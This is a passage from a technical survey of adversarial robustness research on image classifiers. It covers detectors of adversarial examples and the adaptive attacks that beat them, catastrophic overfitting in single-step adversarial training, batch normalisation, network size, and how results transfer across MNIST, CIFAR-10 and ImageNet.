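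This conclusion is the same kind that Frei and colleagues reached, but it comes from ordinary convolutional networks and images that resemble real ones. It removes the objection that no robust classifier may exist, which the separation measurements on CIFAR-10 could not settle. Richardson and Weiss saw the same trend on real images, but the best classifier for those images is unknown. Kernel methods are also much less accurate than convolutional networks on photographs, so their robustness does not show that a network could be equally robust without losing accuracy.

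Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used synthetic images of characters, for which they knew every valid variation. Ordinary adversarial examples lay outside the set of valid images, which agrees with the report by Xiong and colleagues that adversarial examples commonly lie where the data are sparse. An attacker confined to the valid set could still find errors, but these were ordinary test errors, and training against them improved standard accuracy. On real datasets, Stutz and colleagues had to estimate the set of valid images with a generative model, and an error in that model can make a valid image look invalid.

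### Where the step to photographs fails

The step that fails most often is changing the proposed cause in real images while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can set the covariance, the sparsity of the features or the number of clusters in synthetic data, but they usually cannot even measure these in photographs, because that would require knowing the true features. Instead, they adversarially train a network and check whether the proposed cause has changed as expected. Adversarial training changes the network's accuracy, features and use of frequencies all at once, so several explanations can pass the same check.

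The relabelling experiment avoids this problem because it changes the data directly, and Crawford and colleagues reproduced its main result. Researchers could test the clustering explanation in a similar way using CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones. They could train one network on the broad labels and another on the fine ones, then test both on the broad task with the same images, budget and attack. There is no comparable test yet for superposition.

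## Findings and defences moved from one dataset to another

Many results also fail to carry over from one image dataset to another, even when they don't depend on synthetic data. Some defences worked on MNIST but did nothing on CIFAR-10. Some training methods worked on every dataset, but the budget at which they broke down varied by dataset. A few findings have so far held on every dataset they have been tried on.

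### Detectors of adversarial examples

A defender can try to detect attacked images and refuse to classify them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used their own attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes a network choose a particular wrong class. They first ran it without regard to the detector, then in versions designed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

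One of the detectors, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies and ranks them by how much variation each accounts for. On MNIST, attacked digits had far larger values than ordinary digits along the lowest-ranked directions. This is because MNIST digits have a blank margin, where pixels are 0 in almost every image. The last 74 of the 784 directions consist mainly of these edge pixels and contain almost no variation. An attack that changes every pixel slightly makes these pixels non-zero, which is easy to detect. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank margin, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and ordinary ones. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by leaving an image's values along the lowest-ranked directions unchanged.

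The second example, by Feinman and colleagues, looks at a network's last hidden layer. If F(x) is that layer's output for an image x, and X_t is the set of training images in the class t that the network assigns to x, the detector computes

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|F(x)-F(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where σ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. A low value means that the image is unlike the training images of its supposed class, so the detector rejects it. This worked on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a higher value than the original 80% of the time, so the detector would have rejected the wrong one. Carlini and Wagner point out that the detector is close to a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and that similar classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

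Of the detectors that failed on CIFAR-10, the kernel density detector was the most effective on MNIST, but an attacker who knew about it could still beat it. Carlini and Wagner modified the attack to penalise low-density images. The average ℓ2 change needed on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which a person can begin to notice.

| Detector | Attacked MNIST images | Attacked CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
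| Principal components of the image | Detectable | No detectable difference |
| Kernel density | Detectable | More typical than the original in 80% of cases |
| Network trained to recognise attacks | About 98% detected | 70% detected, with 40% false alarms |
| Disagreement under dropout | 75% detected | 95% detected |

These results are for attacks that ignore the detector. The last row shows that MNIST is not always the easier dataset to defend. The detector in that row runs the network 30 times with dropout on and rejects images for which the outputs vary. An attack designed to fool it succeeded 98% of the time on both datasets. The attack needed an average change of 3.68 on MNIST, nearly twice the usual size, and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the usual size but still invisible to a person.

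The dataset does not explain every failure. Li and Li tested another detector, which examines a network's internal layers, on ImageNet with an older attack. It caught 80% of attacked images with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tested it with a stronger attack and measured 62% detection with 37% false alarms on MNIST, and 56% detection with 40% false alarms on CIFAR-10. The detector did about equally badly on both datasets, so the change of attack probably matters more than the change of dataset.

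### Single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each training image needs several gradient computations. Training against FGSM needs only one, so it is much faster, and researchers tried it first. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), FGSM training cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) and obtained robustness to single-step attacks. They also noticed that some networks did better on attacked images than on ordinary ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, so the change to the image carries information about the label that a network can learn to use.

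Networks trained this way often had no robustness to PGD, as Mądry and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a small modification could fix this. Their method starts from a random point δ₀ within the budget, takes one step of size α, and cuts off any part of the change that exceeds ε:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big), \qquad \delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon).$$

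With α = 1.25ε, this nearly matched training methods that need more computation on three datasets. The table gives accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. The comparison is with PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with "free" adversarial training on ImageNet. "Free" training reuses each batch several times and updates the attack and the weights from the same gradients.

| Dataset and budget | Single-step training with random start | More expensive method |
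|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 43.4% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30.2% | 31.1% |

On MNIST, Wong and colleagues also computed the exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 with a verification method that proves whether a harmful change exists. It was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, so gradient masking cannot explain the result at that budget.

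The method is fragile, however. On CIFAR-10, the same training without the random start gave 0.00% robust accuracy, and so did a random start with a step of 16/255 instead of 10/255. In both cases the network first became fairly robust, then lost all its robustness to PGD within a few passes through the data, while its accuracy under FGSM went up. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described, which is gradual and shows up only on test images, it reduces robust accuracy to zero even on the training images, so a quick PGD test on one training batch is enough to detect it. Stopping at that point gave the network without a random start 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71.1% standard accuracy.

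### When the collapse happens

FGSM assumes that the loss changes linearly with the image. If the network's loss is strongly curved, a full step can fail to raise the loss, even though a smaller step in a slightly different direction would have caused an error. The network then trains only on harmless attacks, which no longer make it more robust.

The perturbation budget most clearly affects whether FGSM training collapses. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training without a random start works at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 but collapses at 8/255. With a random start, it works at larger budgets but still collapses if the budget is large enough. The training schedule also matters. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) observed the collapse around the 13th pass through the data, while *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) observed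 it after the 19th and found a similar collapse on CIFAR-100.

FGSM-based training can work on MNIST at a budget of ε = 0.3, nearly ten times the budget at which plain FGSM training fails on CIFAR-10, so the absolute size of ε cannot alone determine when training fails. But the method can also be unreliable on MNIST. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks from ten random seeds with an earlier randomised version of FGSM by Tramèr and colleagues. Robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, which suggests that only some of the runs collapsed. Wong and colleagues' own version averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation under 1 point.

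The ImageNet experiments used perturbation budgets of at most 4/255 and only 15 passes through the data, so they do not show that ImageNet networks resist the collapse better than CIFAR-10 networks do. The experiments also used a different network design for each of the three datasets.

### Provoking the collapse by changing the images

A cleaner test keeps the network and the budget fixed and changes the data. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

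$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

Here v(y) is a coarse pattern of +1s and −1s for class y, and β sets its strength. They then ran FGSM training at budgets ε of 4/255 and 6/255, at which training on the original images does not collapse. When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the patterns and trained normally. When β was much larger, the patterns alone were enough to classify the images robustly. When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero.

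A simplified case with two classes shows why the middle range is special. Let the pattern be a direction u of length 1, added to one class and subtracted from the other, so that x̃ = x + βyu with y = ±1. Photographs already vary a little along u, by at most some amount γ in either direction. A classifier that looks only at u then has a margin of at least

$$y\,u^\top \tilde{x} = \beta + y\,u^\top x \ge \beta - \gamma.$$

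A classifier that relies only on the pattern makes no errors on unmodified images once β exceeds γ, but it withstands ℓ2 attacks only up to size β − γ. If ε is larger than β − γ, a robust classifier must also use what the photograph shows, while an ordinary one can still rely on the pattern.

With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, PGD training produced a network that used both the patterns and the photographs. FGSM training did the same until about the eighth pass through the data, when it collapsed and the network began to rely almost entirely on the patterns. The curvature of the loss rose steeply under both methods before the collapse. It then levelled off under PGD training but ended up about 100 times as high under FGSM training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the network makes its loss more curved to combine the two kinds of feature, and that this makes FGSM ineffective as a side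 effect, after which the network can drop the harder features.

They checked this by removing from the photographs everything that overlapped with the patterns, which makes γ zero. The curvature stayed low, and none of the combinations of β and ε they had tried before caused a collapse. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in the altered datasets. On the original CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the curvature changes in the same way, but nobody knows which natural features have the role of the patterns.

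High-frequency detail may be one reason FGSM training fails on CIFAR-10. When a low-pass filter removed this detail from the images, FGSM training at 8/255 gave 47.0% robust accuracy instead of 0.0%, close to the 49.7% from PGD training on the same images. At 16/255, FGSM training still ended at 0.0% with the filter.

The added patterns also caused collapses on CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. After the collapse on ImageNet-100, even PGD with 50 steps failed to find adversarial examples, while AutoAttack showed that the networks were not robust. The two tests agreed on the other datasets. A PGD check that reliably exposes the collapse on CIFAR-10 may therefore miss it on larger photographs.

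Two other studies trace the collapse to particular images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped CIFAR-10 training images by gradient size and trained a network on each group. As the step size grew, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before the collapse, a few training images begin to have a lower loss after the single-step attack than before it. A curved loss would produce such images, and discouraging them during training prevented the collapse.

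### Mixing in unmodified images

Early adversarial training, which used ordinary and attacked images together, gives real robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but its effect was different on ImageNet. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tried it there with attacks aimed at one particular wrong class and a budget of 16/255, four times the customary one. The table shows the accuracy of a 152-layer residual network under PGD with different numbers of steps.

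| Training images | Unmodified | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Half unmodified, half attacked | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Half and half, separate batch normalisation | 64.4% | 51.8% | 40.9% | 38.3% |
| Half and half, group normalisation | 67.5% | 52.1% | 41.9% | 39.0% |

Under 10 steps, the mixture looks better than training on attacked images alone. Under 2,000 steps, it keeps only about half as much accuracy.

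Xie and Yuille blame batch normalisation, which Xie, Tan and colleagues had also found to work less well when a batch mixes ordinary and attacked images. The last two rows support this explanation, since keeping separate averages for the two kinds of image nearly restored the robustness, as did group normalisation, which computes its averages within a single image. At a budget of 8/255, mixing caused no such problem on ImageNet, so the large budget is part of the cause. Xie and Yuille suggest that the two kinds of image differ less on simpler datasets, as they do at smaller budgets.

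### Larger networks

The benefit of network size has carried over between datasets more reliably. Mądry and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using ordinary images, FGSM attacks or PGD attacks. Under PGD training, the loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew. Larger networks were also harder to fool with attacks made on other networks.

Xie and Yuille changed only the depth of an ImageNet network and trained each version on attacked images alone.

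| Layers | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (2,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

The 152-layer network does better here than in the previous table because its batch normalisation averages were fixed for the last 10 passes through the data. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, whereas under ordinary training it raised standard accuracy by only 0.5. Each additional point of robust accuracy still took a considerable and growing number of layers, with 638 layers giving just 4.5 points more than 152.

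*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes that larger networks are truly more robust. In its tests, wider networks better resisted attacks that follow the gradient of the training loss, but not the optimisation attack of Carlini and Wagner. This is a reasonable warning about networks without adversarial training, which a strong attack can nearly always fool whatever their size. For adversarially trained networks, there is stronger evidence that size helps. Xie and Yuille's gains from size lasted through 2,000 attack steps, and the formulas that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted on CIFAR-10 include a similar benefit. The benefit depends on having enough data, since Ding and colleagues' widest CIFAR-10 network was slightly less robust on test images than a narrower one.

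### A power law for small budgets

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that, for small budgets, the error an attack causes grows as a power of ε on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and even random data. The paper attributes this to the differences between a network's scores.

Let m(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that the network is right when m(x) is positive. If ε is small enough for the scores to change in a straight line, an ℓ∞ attack can lower m by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. The attack therefore succeeds when

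$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_1} \le \varepsilon.$$

The quantity r(x) is roughly the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary. If ρ(r) is the density of these distances over the correctly classified images, the extra error is

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon} \rho(r)\,dr \approx \rho(0)\,\varepsilon.$$

The error grows in proportion to ε (a power law with exponent 1) as long as some images lie arbitrarily close to the boundary and their density changes smoothly there. For example, if 2% of the images are spread evenly within 1/255 of the boundary, an attack with a budget of 0.5/255 succeeds on 1% of all images. If the density instead rises from zero like r^k, where r is the distance from the boundary, the exponent is k + 1.

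The law holds on such different data because the argument does not depend on what the images show, and it applies equally to random data and photographs. Differences between datasets and networks enter through ρ(0), the share of images near the boundary. The law does not predict ρ(0), so it does little to explain why CIFAR-10 networks are easier to fool than MNIST networks.

The argument also stops applying when the classifier leaves a gap around its boundary. Rounding leaves such a gap on MNIST, and adversarially trained MNIST networks nearly do. Strong curvature also breaks the straight-line assumption, so the argument shouldn't apply to a network after catastrophic overfitting, except at very small budgets.

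The experiments predate AutoAttack, and no published work seems to have rechecked them with it. Stronger attacks would probably change the results little for ordinary networks at very small budgets, because the scores change almost linearly over such small distances and a single gradient step is then nearly optimal. The results for networks with masked gradients are more doubtful.

### Choosing datasets for an evaluation

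After testing the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to evaluate defences on more than MNIST. Defences originally tested only on MNIST typically could not classify CIFAR-10 images accurately, failed to detect even FGSM there, or resisted attacks less well than other defences. A survey from the same year, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), went further and called ImageNet the best dataset for evaluating attacks, arguing that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are easy both to attack and to defend. Similarly, when a defence was reported to work on both MNIST and a larger dataset, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke a series of published defences, attacked it only on the larger one.

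That rule saves effort when the aim is to refute a defence, but it is less useful for explaining why a defence works. The dropout detector looked better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and the mixed training recipe works on CIFAR-10 and, on ImageNet, fails only at a large budget. Researchers often use targeted attacks on ImageNet, which also makes those results hard to compare with the others. A network that resists being pushed into one chosen class out of 1,000 may still be easy to push into some other wrong class.

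The most useful second dataset is one that lacks the property a defence might depend on. Any dataset without a blank margin would have exposed the problem with the detector that relied on principal components, and so would MNIST digits with a little noise added at the edges. For single-step training, it is more informative to test a range of budgets on the same dataset, since success at 6/255 on CIFAR-10 does not show whether the method works at 8/255.

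The attack has to change with the dataset. A 10-step PGD attack ranked two ImageNet training recipes in the wrong order, and a 50-step attack did not reveal a collapse on ImageNet-100. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (February 2019) gives a checklist of common mistakes in such tests, but describes it as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation and the common mistakes as likely to change over time.

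Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use much the same image collections, though MNIST has become less prominent. Crawford and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and Salvatore and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, among others. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* uses MNIST alongside CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* uses none of the usual collections. These papers are not a representative sample, but they suggest that researchers now try ideas first on CIFAR-10, as they did on MNIST in 2017.
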